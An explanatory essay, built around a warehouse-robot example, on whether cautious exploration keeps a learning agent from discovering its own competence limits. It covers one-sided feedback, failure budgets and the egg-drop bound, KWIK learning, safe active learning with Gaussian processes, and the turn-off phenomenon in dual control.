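# Does cautious behaviour during training stop an agent from learning its own limits?

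## What it means to know one's limits, and how caution could get in the way

In machine learning and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions and gets results back, such as a robot, a program or a person. Agents learn partly by trial and error, and some errors do serious harm. Researchers call the problem of learning without the worst errors safe exploration, and a 2016 list of concrete problems in AI safety included it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated obstacle courses for robots, came with a short explanation that an agent finds good behaviour by trying things out, and some of what it tries may be dangerous. Methods that keep an agent away from danger may also keep it away from experiences that would have taught it what it can and cannot do.

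Suppose a warehouse robot must lift loads of 1 to 100 kg. It can safely lift up to 70 kg; above that, it drops the crate or damages its arm. Nobody has given the robot this limit, but its software stores an estimate of it. Saying that the robot "believes" something refers only to this stored estimate.

### Limits and self-knowledge

An agent's limit, or competence boundary, is the line between the situations it can handle and those it cannot. For the warehouse robot that line is at 70 kg, though real limits rarely come down to one number. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, tie a machine's competency to a task, a context and a standard set by an evaluator. In their example of a well-stated boundary, a delivery truck can evade a gang of thieves over 80 km with a 200 kg payload, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors stay between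 0 and 30 degrees. The robot's 70 kg limit also changes if the floor is wet or the load is a half-full drum instead of a crate, but a single number is enough when the floor and crate stay the same.

Self-knowledge is how closely an agent's estimate of its chance of success matches its real chance, both below and above its limit. Suppose the robot can lift up to 70 kg and is given every whole-kilogram load from 1 to 100 kg once. If it puts its limit at 50 kg, it predicts 20 too few successes, and if it puts its limit at 90 kg, it predicts 20 too many. If it instead gives every load a 70 per cent chance, it predicts the right total, but its estimates give it no way to tell which loads to refuse.

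The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* separates calibration, the match between overall confidence and overall performance, from sensitivity. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) treats sensitivity as the link between confidence and accuracy from one trial to the next. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) applies both measures to language models and collects the estimate before the attempt, which is when a robot facing a heavy crate would need it. An agent can also be too sure of its estimate. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes this excessive precision from overestimating one's performance. A robot that puts its limit at exactly 50 kg may refuse the same crates as one that puts it somewhere between 50 and 100 kg, but if the true limit is 80 kg, only the first robot is wrong.

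### What the robot gets to see

Exploration means acting to learn, even at some immediate loss or risk. From pass/fail feedback, the robot learns only whether the crate went up, while graded feedback also shows the margin by which the lift succeeded or failed. For example, a motor reading at 60 kg might show that the arm had a little strength to spare.

Either way, the robot gets a reading only if it lifts. This is one-sided feedback, where the agent sees the outcome only when it acts. Theorists call the problem apple tasting, because a shopper finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) gives the example of a bank, which observes repayment only on the loans it approved. A bank can't choose who applies, but the robot can choose its next crate if its owners allow it practice time. *Self-Directed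 Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies learners that have this choice.

The safe set contains the states or actions that an agent can currently show to be safe from its data and assumptions. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, work with a rover on unfamiliar Martian ground and keep two versions of the set. The pessimistic version holds places that are safe with high probability, the optimistic version holds every place that might be safe, and whatever lies between them is unsettled. The rover needs a starting patch that somebody already knows to be safe, since without data it could certify nothing. It also needs a smoothness assumption (a Lipschitz condition), which says that similar situations have similar outcomes and puts a known bound on how fast outcomes can change. A new place s passes the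 safety test if some place s′ in the current safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L·‖s − s′‖ ≥ h,

where l(s′) is the lowest plausible safety reading at s′, L is the bound on the rate of change, and h is the threshold for safety. The rover must also be able to reach the place and come back.

The same calculation works for the warehouse robot. Say it lifts 40 kg, a sensor shows 30 units of spare strength, and the engineers guarantee that each extra kilogram uses at most 2 units. Fifteen more kilograms would use at most 30 units, so every load up to 55 kg can be added to the safe set without another lift. Loads from 56 kg upwards remain unsettled, including the fifteen that the robot could in fact lift.

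Finally, regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy it could have followed. If the robot earns a point for each safe lift and refuses everything above 50 kg, it collects 50 points from the hundred loads where the best policy collects 70, so its regret is 20. Low regret does not imply good self-knowledge. If the robot never receives a load heavier than 40 kg, its regret is zero whether it believes its limit is 50, 70 or 90 kg.

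### Believing too much and believing too little

Ordinary experience corrects a robot's overestimate of its limit but not an underestimate. An overconfident robot that puts its limit at 90 kg will accept an 80 kg crate, fail to lift it, and learn that its estimate was too high. An underconfident robot that puts its limit at 50 kg will refuse a 60 kg crate that it could have lifted, so it gets no evidence that its estimate is too low.

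Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, describe how a person who wrongly thinks a prospect is bad avoids it, and so never gets the information that would correct the mistake. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners who still sample options they think are poor, but less often, like an animal that searches for one kind of plant and comes across the other kind only by accident.

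The asymmetry depends on two conditions. First, because overconfidence corrects itself only through failure, the agent has to survive the failure and be able to learn from it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes recoverable errors. Second, the agent has to act on its estimate, so caution can preserve overconfidence as well as underconfidence. If a rule forbids the overconfident robot from lifting more than 50 kg, its belief in a 90 kg limit can last as long as the underconfident robot's belief in a 50 kg one.

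### Four things called caution

Caution means choosing a known safe action, or doing nothing, when the outcome of another action is uncertain. At least four mechanisms fit that description, and they give the agent different experience to learn from.

A hard safety constraint is a limit on harm that an agent may not exceed for any amount of reward. OpenAI uses constrained reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward while keeping a separate quantity, such as its collision rate, under a ceiling. In ordinary training, the designers fix the penalty for each collision in advance, and a self-driving car that earns enough reward per trip may keep colliding despite the penalty. In constrained training, they fix the acceptable collision rate and raise the penalty until the car complies. Murali and colleagues go further and require the constraint to hold with high probability at every step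 of learning. The difference matters for self-knowledge because a robot must be allowed some failures, such as three dropped crates a month, if it is to risk failing near its limit.

Pessimism means valuing an uncertain option at the low end of its plausible range. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines it exactly. The agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result under those hypotheses. Suppose the robot gives probability 0.2 to a limit of 50 kg, 0.3 to 60 kg, 0.3 to 70 kg and 0.2 to 80 kg, and that a failed lift does more harm than any successful lifts could make up for. With β at 0.5, it keeps only the 60 and 70 kg hypotheses and lifts up to 60 kg. With β at 0.95, it keeps all four and lifts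 only up to 50 kg.

To abstain is to decline to act, or to take a default action whose result is known. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of language models that decline to answer, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method, which is to estimate the model's confidence in a response and withhold the response if that confidence is below a threshold. If a robot must be 95 per cent confident before it attempts a lift, and is 80 per cent confident that it can lift a 60 kg crate, it leaves the crate on the floor and gets no feedback on whether it could have lifted it.

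An agent that defers asks a mentor, a more competent agent, what to do. Plaut and colleagues require that such a learner's average regret, measured against the mentor's performance, shrink towards zero, along with the rate at which it asks. How much the robot learns about itself depends on what the mentor does. If an operator takes control of the robot's arm and lifts 60 kg with it, the robot gets evidence about its own limit, whereas if the operator fetches a forklift, the robot learns only what to do with heavy crates.

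### The rule for acting and the record of doubt

A robot can act pessimistically without holding pessimistic beliefs. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, and considers the worst case only when it picks a policy. The robot with β at 0.95 still assigns a probability of one half to a limit of 70 kg or more, but it doesn't act on that belief.

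Decision theorists drew the same line earlier. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, score an action f as

E_μ[ φ( E_π[ u(f) ] ) ].

Here each π is one possible account of the odds (for the robot, one possible limit), μ is the weight the agent gives each account, and u is the usefulness of an outcome. The curve φ expresses how much the agent dislikes not knowing which account is right. The model separates the agent's beliefs (μ) from its tastes (φ), so two robots with identical beliefs can behave very differently. In the limit of infinite dislike, the agent always plans for the worst account on the list. The economist Larry Epstein challenged the model with thought experiments in 2010, and Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) that the separation still holds. The dispute probably matters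 more for people, whose beliefs an observer has to infer from choices and reports, than for a robot whose engineers can read its probabilities from its memory.

Some learners don't separate their beliefs about what they can do from the values they use to choose. A simple learner may store one running average for each option and use it for both. Even a learner that separates them gains no information about what it hasn't tried. A robot that has never lifted more than 50 kg might reasonably spread its belief about its limit evenly between 50 and 100 kg. It would then estimate an 80 per cent chance of lifting a 60 kg crate and a 40 per cent chance of lifting an 80 kg crate, when the real chances are 100 per cent and zero. Its estimates are reasonable given its experience, but it still knows little about its abilities near the limit.

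### The suspected chain

Caution could keep an agent from learning its limits through a feedback loop, though any of its steps might not hold. A cautious agent makes fewer attempts near its limit, so it gets less information there and estimates the limit inaccurately, which in turn makes it more cautious.

A cautious agent can still work close to its limit if it chooses its permitted actions well. The rover that Murali and colleagues describe considers the spots inside its safe set that border ground whose safety is still undetermined, and heads for the one where it is least certain. The robot could likewise practise with 55 kg rather than 10. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) treats learning within the safe set and enlarging it as separate aims, with a bonus for each.

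Making fewer attempts also does not necessarily mean getting less information. If feedback is graded and performance is assumed to change smoothly with weight, a robot can learn something about lifting 55 kg from a 40 kg lift. It can also learn from a mentor or an identical robot's records about the outcomes of actions it never risked. The link between fewer attempts and less information looks strongest where feedback is pass/fail and the robot can infer little about one situation from another.

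Whether missing information leads to a false estimate depends on what the agent records. An agent that records only a best guess can't distinguish a crate it has good reason to refuse from one it knows nothing about. Jiang and colleagues make a related criticism of lenders that rely on point estimates, and propose considering the uncertainty of each prediction when deciding whom to approve.

A bad estimate leads to more caution only if it is an underestimate, since a robot that overrates itself becomes bolder. But uncertainty alone can also keep a pessimistic robot cautious, because it acts on the low end of a wide range of plausible limits. It can therefore get stuck in the loop without holding any false belief. Someone can break the loop by forcing the robot to make a few attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe an early proposal for apple tasting that randomly turns some refusals into acceptances,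 less often as time passes. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes accept a 90 kg crate. Denrell and March warn more generally that whatever protects a learner from giving up on good options too early also keeps it with bad ones for longer.

### What kinds of evidence bear on it

Mathematical models can show that, under stated assumptions, caution must keep an agent from learning its limits, or that it cannot, but they can't show how often a real warehouse or clinic meets those assumptions. In simulators, crashes do no damage, so researchers can compare a cautious learning agent with a reckless one and then test both well past their limits. Researchers have less freedom to do this with physical robots, but those trials include real friction and noise.

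Laboratory experiments on people can isolate the effect of one-sided feedback by hiding or revealing the outcome of a gamble the person declined, but the stakes are usually small and the limits are rarely physical. Observational studies of infants, therapy patients and trainees involve real stakes and physical limits, but they seldom show what would have happened if people had made the attempts they avoided. People who hold back may also differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to caution.

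Language models are unusually convenient subjects for this question because experimenters can find out whether a model could have done a task it declined, which is impossible with a surgeon who declined to operate. Barkan and colleagues offer a model a series of coding contracts, each of which earns a dollar for success and loses a dollar for failure. They record the model's stated chance of success separately from its decision to accept or decline. The model sees the outcomes only of the contracts it accepts, but the experimenters also know which of the declined tasks it could have solved.

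## How many failures it takes to find a limit

How quickly the warehouse robot can find its 70 kg limit depends on who picks the test loads and how many crates it may drop. The easiest case to start with is one where dropping a crate carries no penalty.

### Choosing which loads to test

In active learning, the learner chooses the cases for which it is given the correct answer, called a label. For the robot, a case is a load and the label is "lifts" or "drops". Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, describe active learning as designing experiments step by step to learn a task from fewer labels. The saving in labels is easy to calculate for a single threshold on a line.

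Suppose the loads are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the learner has to find the limit to within a distance e. A learner that can't choose its loads receives random ones with their labels, and takes the heaviest load marked "lifts" as its estimate. The estimate is off by more than e only if no example fell in the stretch of length e just below the limit. Each random example misses that stretch with probability 1 − e, so m examples all miss it with probability (1 − e)^m. Getting this below 5 per cent takes about 3/e examples, which is 300 if e is 0.01, or one kilogram on the robot's scale.

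A learner that can choose its examples asks for the label at the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the limit. Each answer halves that interval, so after q answers its length is 1/2^q, and log₂(1/e) labels are enough to locate the limit to within e. That is 7 labels when e is 0.01. When e is 0.001, it is 10 labels, compared with about 3,000 random examples. Most random examples are wasted because they land far from the limit, where earlier labels have already settled the answer.

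With a limit of 70 kg, the halving robot lifts 50 kg, drops 75, lifts 62 and 68, drops 71, then lifts 69 and 70. It finds its limit in seven tests, two of them failures. A robot too weak to lift even 1 kg would drop 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1 kg in turn. Halving picks loads the robot is about as likely to drop as to lift, so it learns a lot from each test but can also drop many crates.

### A budget of failures

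Now suppose the robot may make n lifts and fail at most k of them. Let N(n, k) be the largest number of load levels it can be sure of sorting into "liftable" and "too heavy". If the first lift fails, only the lighter levels are still in doubt, and the robot has n − 1 lifts and k − 1 failures left. If it succeeds, only the heavier levels are in doubt, with n − 1 lifts and all k failures left. The best first load leaves as many levels on each side as the robot could still sort out:

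N(n, k) = N(n − 1, k − 1) + 1 + N(n − 1, k).

N is zero when either n or k is zero, and from there the rule builds up to

N(n, k) = C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of n. Counting records gives the same result. A series of lifts leaves a record of successes and failures, C(n, i) is the number of records with exactly i failures, and each record can identify only one limit. The sum omits the record with no failures, which belongs to a robot that can lift everything. A hundred load levels therefore allow 101 possible limits, from 0 to 100 kg.

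For the robot's 100 levels, the formula gives these worst cases:

| Failures allowed | Lifts needed |
|---|---|
| none | no number is enough |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 or more | 7 |

With unlimited failures, the sum for n lifts is 2^n − 1, so six lifts cover 63 levels and seven cover 127. Allowing only five failures works just as well, since seven lifts still cover 119 levels, but with four they cover only 98.

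With two failures allowed, n lifts can cover n(n + 1)/2 loads, which is 91 for 13 lifts and 105 for 14. The robot tries 14 kg, then 27, 39, 50, 60, 69 and 77. Each step is a kilogram shorter because the robot has one fewer lift left. If its limit is 70 kg, it drops the 77 kg crate. With only one failure left, it can't skip any loads, so it goes back to 70 kg, lifts that, and drops 71. This is the egg-dropping puzzle, which asks for the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when there are only two eggs to break. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, put the number of drops needed for k floors at roughly √(2k).

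If the robot is allowed only one failure, it has to start at 1 kg and add one kilogram at a time. If it jumped from 40 to 42 kg and dropped the crate, it could not tell whether its limit was 40 or 41 kg, and it could not test 41 kg without risking a second failure. A robot whose limit is 70 kg makes 71 lifts, and one whose limit is 99 or 100 kg makes all 100.

With no failures allowed, the robot may attempt only loads it already knows it can lift. It learns nothing about its limit from those lifts, however many it makes. This result depends on the feedback being pass/fail and on the robot not assuming smoothness.

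The second permitted failure saves 86 lifts, and all later ones together save only seven more. The number of permitted failures also determines how quickly the number of lifts grows with accuracy. Finding the limit to within e requires distinguishing about 1/e levels, which takes about log₂(1/e) lifts with unlimited failures, √(2/e) with two and 1/e with one. A learner that may fail only once therefore does little better than one that receives random examples, even though it chooses every load itself.

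Prior knowledge shortens the search. If the engineers certify every load up to 40 kg, searching the remaining 60 levels takes 60 lifts when one failure is allowed, 11 when two are allowed, and 6 when any number is allowed. If no failures are allowed, the agent still can't test those levels.

The calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but real failures seldom are. The robot that adds a kilogram at a time drops only one crate, which is one kilogram over its limit, whereas a robot that searches by halving and has a limit of 26 kg starts by trying to lift 50 kg. If small overloads are harmless and large ones bend the arm, the slower search could be the better choice even though it takes more lifts.

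### A learner that says "I don't know"

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) describe a framework, KWIK, in which a learner gets information only by saying "I don't know". The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, one of which is true. At each step the environment presents a case, possibly the hardest one available, and the learner either answers or says "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it sees the outcome for that case, sometimes with noise. The run fails if any answer is more than ε from the truth, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must stay under a bound B(ε, δ), which ideally grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

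When there is no noise and H is finite, the bound is |H| − 1, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits what it has seen. If they all agree about a new case, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", sees the outcome, and deletes the hypotheses that the outcome contradicts, of which there is always at least one. With 101 possible limits, a KWIK version of the warehouse robot would say "I don't know" at most 100 times. It would reach 100 if it could lift every crate and the crates arrived from lightest to heaviest.

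Finding a limit takes more failures when outcomes are noisy. Suppose the robot sometimes lifts a 70 kg crate and sometimes drops it, and must estimate its chance of success. Li, Littman and Walsh give the bound (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) for the number of outcomes it needs. To get within 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1) with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the robot needs 185 outcomes at that one load. If they all come from real lifts and the true chance of success is 70 per cent, the robot will drop the crate about 55 times.

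Avoiding every mistake can also make learning slow when there is no noise. Sayedi and colleagues consider a problem like a lock that only one of 2^n codes opens. A learner that answers "no" to every code makes only one mistake, which reveals the right code. A KWIK learner isn't allowed to guess, so it may have to say "I don't know" to 2^n − 1 codes before it is sure. They therefore allow the learner a few mistakes. When only a small minority of the remaining hypotheses disagrees with the rest, the learner gives the majority's answer, and if that is wrong, only the minority is left to search. Allowing one mistake lowers the bound on "I don't know" answers from |H| − 1 to about √(2|H|), or from 100 to 14 for the robot. The numbers match the egg puzzle because a KWIK learner allowed k mistakes is like someone with k + 1 eggs.

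*Knows What It Knows* uses a small navigation problem to show what its framework adds to ordinary estimation. An agent travels repeatedly between two points and can take any of three paths, whose costs follow an unknown formula. It tries the middle path and finds that it costs 13. If it then fits a plausible formula to the costs it has seen, it predicts that the other two paths would cost 14 each, so it keeps taking the middle path and never discovers that the top one costs 12. A KWIK agent works out which costs its data determine. It finds that the cost of one stretch of the top path is undetermined, provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, and tries the top path. A pessimistic agent that also knew the cost was undetermined would have stayed on the middle path.

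### Asking a teacher and trying it yourself

Halving and KWIK both count labels, regardless of whether getting a label requires a failure. If an engineer with a load table can tell the robot whether a given weight is too heavy, the robot can find its 70 kg limit by halving, with seven questions and no dropped crates. It then knows its limit fully with a failure budget of zero. The table above rules out that combination only for a robot that has to lift in order to learn.

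When a KWIK learner declines to answer, it is told the answer. A robot that leaves a crate on the floor gets no such feedback. It is like the learner in *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023), which receives no label when it declines. Li, Littman and Walsh remark that KWIK separates asking for a sample from predicting a particular result, while apple tasting combines them.

Their framework nevertheless grew out of problems in which the agent has to act. One algorithm they drew on was Rmax, which marks each situation as known or unknown and encourages the agent to visit the unknown ones. Such an agent treats "I don't know" as a reason to explore. The KWIK bound limits how many of these visits it makes but doesn't account for their consequences. A delivery robot may lose only some time by visiting a hundred unfamiliar corridors, but it could lose an arm by lifting a hundred unfamiliar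 crates.

### Safe active learning

Engineers who test machinery usually have to try a setting to learn whether it is safe. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, designed a method for machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines, which a badly chosen measurement can damage. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a best estimate at every point and a margin of uncertainty, which narrows near points already measured. The method uses these models to learn how the machine behaves and to classify settings as safe or unsafe. It looks for the most informative measurements while avoiding settings it judges unsafe. Schreiter and colleagues proved an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on holding up an inverted pendulum.

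Extending the approach to machines whose behaviour depends on their recent past, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, plan whole sequences of settings, called trajectories. The learner runs the trajectory about which its model is most uncertain, provided that

P(trajectory is safe) > 1 − α.

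If the engineers will accept a probability δ of any failure in N trajectories, they can set α to δ/N, since the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the chances for each trajectory. For a 5 per cent risk over 250 trajectories, α is 0.0002. The guarantee assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct from the start. Zimmer and colleagues note that an algorithm required to be 100 per cent safe would never leave the area where it began. A Gaussian process gives every untested point some chance of being unsafe, so a tolerance of zero has the same effect here as allowing the robot zero failures.

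Capping the risk of each test has a different effect from capping the total number of failures. Suppose the robot considers all 101 possible limits, from 0 to 100 kg, equally likely and may attempt a lift only if its chance of failing is at most 5 per cent. It can't start by halving the range, because the first lift would fail about half the time. The heaviest load it may try first is 5 kg, followed by 9, 13 and 17, and the steps shrink as fewer possible limits remain. If its limit is 70 kg, it finds that limit exactly after 30 lifts, dropping one crate. A robot that can lift 100 kg never finds its limit. Once it has lifted 82 kg, 19 possible limits remain, so adding another kilogram carries a 1 in 19 risk of failure, which the rule forbids. It still correctly believes that its limit is between 82 and 100 kg, but it can't narrow that range.

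Zimmer and colleagues tested their method on a high-pressure fluid injection system, of the kind that feeds fuel to car engines, where the pressure must not exceed 18 MPa. An expert chose a safe starting point, and the learner began with 25 trajectories around it, then planned 250 more. They compared it over five repetitions with a learner that picked at random among trajectories passing the same safety test. They also measured how changing α affected the model's error and the share of unsafe trajectories. The main comparison set α at 0.5 or higher, far too loose for the δ/N rule to guarantee anything. The system could tolerate this because it stopped a trajectory as soon as the pressure passed the maximum, so most failures did little harm.

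The successor by Li, Toussaint and colleagues replaces the repeated calculations with a neural network that they train in advance on simulated machines. The training rewards informative measurements and a low chance of an unsafe one, but gives no extra reward for reducing that chance below 5 per cent. When they moved this threshold towards zero, safety dominated the training at the expense of exploration. They tested the network on two mathematical functions, data on a glide-back booster, engine measurements and a fluid system with seven inputs. On every task, more than 95 per cent of its measurements were safe. It chose them 10 to 600 times faster than the conventional methods, and its models were about as accurate, though slightly less so on one function and on the fluid system. The network has no formal safety guarantee, but Li, Toussaint and colleagues point out that the guarantees of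 older methods depend on well-chosen model settings, which engineers rarely have in practice.

On all five tasks, the network also learned more accurate models than a method that chose at random among the points it judged safe. The choice of permitted tests therefore affected what was learned, even under the same 5 per cent tolerance. But the researchers measured accuracy only on safe test data, so the result covers only the safe side of the limit. By that measure, a robot that predicts its performance well up to 70 kg scores just as highly if it cannot predict what happens at 75 kg.

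Safe learners can also miss things they could have done. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) describes how they explore outwards from where they start and become less certain beyond the edge of the safe set they can reach. If a second safe region lies beyond an unsafe gap, they classify it as unsafe and never visit it. For example, if an engine shakes dangerously at medium speeds but runs smoothly at high ones, a learner that starts at low speed can't cross the gap. The paper proposes adding data from a related task, such as measurements of a similar engine. In its experiments, learners with such data explored several separate safe regions and needed fewer measurements of their own.

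## Models in which caution stops the learning

The safe learners that Schreiter, Zimmer and their colleagues built choose their tests in order to learn. Most controllers only try to perform well, and they learn whatever their actions happen to reveal. In 1960 the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum recognised that a controller for a machine nobody has fully measured has to both steer the machine and find out how it responds. He called this dual control, as Klenske and Hennig recount in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The two tasks conflict because strong inputs usually reveal more about the machine but control it worse.

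### The turn-off phenomenon

Suppose the warehouse robot nudges a trolley with an electric motor. When it sends a current of u amps, the trolley gets a push of y newtons, where

y = b·u + e.

Here b is the strength of the motor, and e is a random jolt with mean zero and variance s². The robot's goal is to keep y close to a target r, but it has only an estimate B of b, with variance p. If the motor can take at most 20 amps, the hardest push it can give is 20b on average, so the robot's uncertainty about b is also uncertainty about its limit.

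The expected squared distance from the target is

E[(y − r)²] = (B·u − r)² + p·u² + s².

The first term is the miss the robot would expect if B were exact. The second term grows with u because every extra amp multiplies whatever error B contains. The value of u that makes the sum smallest is the cautious control,

u = B·r / (B² + p).

A controller that ignores its uncertainty sends r/B instead, an approach engineers call certainty equivalence. With B at 1 and r at 10, it sends 10 amps. The cautious robot sends 5 amps if p is 1 and 1 amp if p is 9.

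Each push also gives the robot some information about b. By the standard formula for combining an estimate with a noisy measurement, the variance falls from p to p·s²/(s² + u²p), a reduction of p²u²/(s² + u²p). Under cautious control, the numerator p²u² equals B²r²·(p/(B² + p))², which is less than B²r², and the denominator is at least s². One push therefore removes less than B²r²/s² of variance, however uncertain the robot is.

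The value of b may also drift, as a motor's strength does when it heats up or wears. Drift adds to the variance p between pushes. If it adds more than B²r²/s² each time, p grows at every step, and the robot pushes more gently and gets less information about b from each push. For example, if r and s are both 10 and B is 0.1, a push removes less than 0.01 from p. If drift adds 0.05 between pushes and B stays the same, 100 pushes take p from 1 to more than 5, and the current drops from about 1 amp to less than 0.2. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. Klenske and Hennig credit it to work by Aoki in 1967, and Wittenmark studied it in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

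A robot that has turned itself off doesn't believe anything false, since its large p correctly records how little it knows about b.

If b is constant, p can't rise, so uncertainty and caution can't keep increasing each other. With r and s at 10 and B at 1, fifteen cautious pushes bring p from 9 to just under 1, and the current climbs from 1 amp to about 5. Learning can still stall when the estimate B is near zero, because the ceiling on learning contains B². A robot that starts with B at exactly zero sends no current and learns nothing, so B stays at zero permanently, even though b never changes. An estimate that noise has carried close to zero can also stay there for a long time, especially if the target is small compared with the noise. The lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2026) reaches a similar practical conclusion, that cautious control suits systems whose parameters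 are constant or nearly so but is unsuitable for varying systems in general. It adds that turn-off usually happens when the gain b or the control signal is small.

Engineers have several repairs. They can set a minimum size for the input, cap the variance, add a small test signal, or change the cost so that it rewards precise estimates. One law that Ritschel gives becomes, for the trolley,

u = B·r / (B² − ρp),

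where the designer picks ρ. Setting ρ to −1 gives cautious control and setting it to 0 gives certainty equivalence. A positive ρ makes the robot push harder the less it knows: with r at 10, B and p at 1 and ρ at 0.5, it sends 20 amps. The formula breaks down once ρp reaches B², and it still gives no current when B is zero. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, notes that many practical designs start from a cautious controller and add probing in some such way, because the exact solution takes too much computation.

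### How much probing is worth

Klenske and Hennig point out that cautious control is exactly optimal for a controller with one step left, because such a controller has no later use for information. When they worked out the two-step problem by sampling, the best first input was a moderate push in either direction rather than zero. An agent looking only one step ahead would have had no reason to make that push. The expected cost also rose faster around that optimum than it would for a controller that treated its estimate as certain, so the best policy combined probing with caution.

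Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured how much such probing helps. In their system, a controller tries to keep a state x near zero over two periods. In each period, the new x is a fraction of the old x, plus a constant c, plus the controller's input multiplied by an unknown gain b. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared states and the weighted squared inputs. Bar-Shalom and Tse compared five methods on seven sets of parameters, averaging 10,000 simulated runs for each. One method ignored uncertainty. Another was cautious but didn't account for what it might learn later. Two were adaptive methods by the economists MacRae and Chow. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method penalised the uncertainty that would remain at the next decision, which encouraged probing. They also searched for the best possible first input.

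In Case IV the starting estimate of b is zero, so an input is as likely to push x the wrong way as the right way. The four methods other than the probing method all chose u = 0. Zero input leaves the estimate at zero, so their second input was zero too, and their loss of 24.10 is the loss from leaving the system alone for both periods. The probing method chose 2.40 and had a loss of 18.70. The best first input was 1.67, with a loss of 17.60. The probing method's input was over 40 per cent too large, but it still achieved more than four fifths of the possible reduction in loss.

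The other cases came out very differently:

| Case | Ignores uncertainty | Cautious | Probing | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.158 | 17.239 | 17.350 | 17.230 |
| II | 17.178 | 12.533 | 12.652 | 12.497 |
| III | 18.474 | 14.554 | 15.070 | 14.538 |
| IV | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | 2.114 | 1.889 | 1.933 | 1.881 |
| VI | 1.563 | 1.414 | 1.422 | 1.411 |
| VII | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

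Case II has the same parameters as Case IV except that the starting estimate of b is −0.5. That is enough to make the cautious controller send an input of 2.69 to counter the constant push, and it learns a good deal about b from the result. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this accidental learning. It was effective enough to bring the cautious method within 0.5 per cent of the optimum in five of the six remaining cases, and within 5 per cent in Case VII. In all six, the probing method did slightly worse than the cautious one, and ignoring uncertainty was also worse than caution, by 37 per cent in Case II.

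So caution barely reduced performance when the controller had some other reason to act, but reduced it a lot when there was no other reason. The two-period design probably favours caution, though, because only one later decision can use what the first input reveals. Bar-Shalom and Tse wanted tests with longer horizons.

Later work on a gain that changes over time is more favourable to probing. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, computed an approximately optimal dual controller for such a system, and it performed much better than both the cautious controller and certainty equivalence. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, simulated a dual controller that had little trouble with a gain that varied tenfold and changed sign halfway through. It began probing well before the change of sign, and switched between caution and probing as the gain passed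 through zero, where a merely cautious controller is most likely to turn off. Åström also reports that the dual controller acts more strongly than the others when estimates are poor and errors are moderate, but behaves much like the cautious one when errors are large. They presumably behave alike then because a large error already calls for a large input, which also helps the controller learn.

### When the best controller waits

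One reason a controller that looks ahead may still choose not to probe is that its actions may not affect what it learns. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) restates Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem that, for a linear system with a quadratic cost, a controller loses nothing by treating its estimates as exact if and only if its inputs cannot change how precise those estimates will be. If the robot knows its motor perfectly but its position sensor is equally blurry everywhere, moving boldly would not sharpen its estimate of where it is, so it has no reason to probe. If the sensor worked better in some places than in others, probing would have value again.

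The best policy may also delay exploration. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) designs a controller for the worst case and simulates it on an unstable system whose starting state is close to a direction in which the system settles without control. The controller does nothing for three steps, because exploration isn't worthwhile there, and it collects no information about the unknown parameters. At the fourth step it randomises its input once and quickly learns them.

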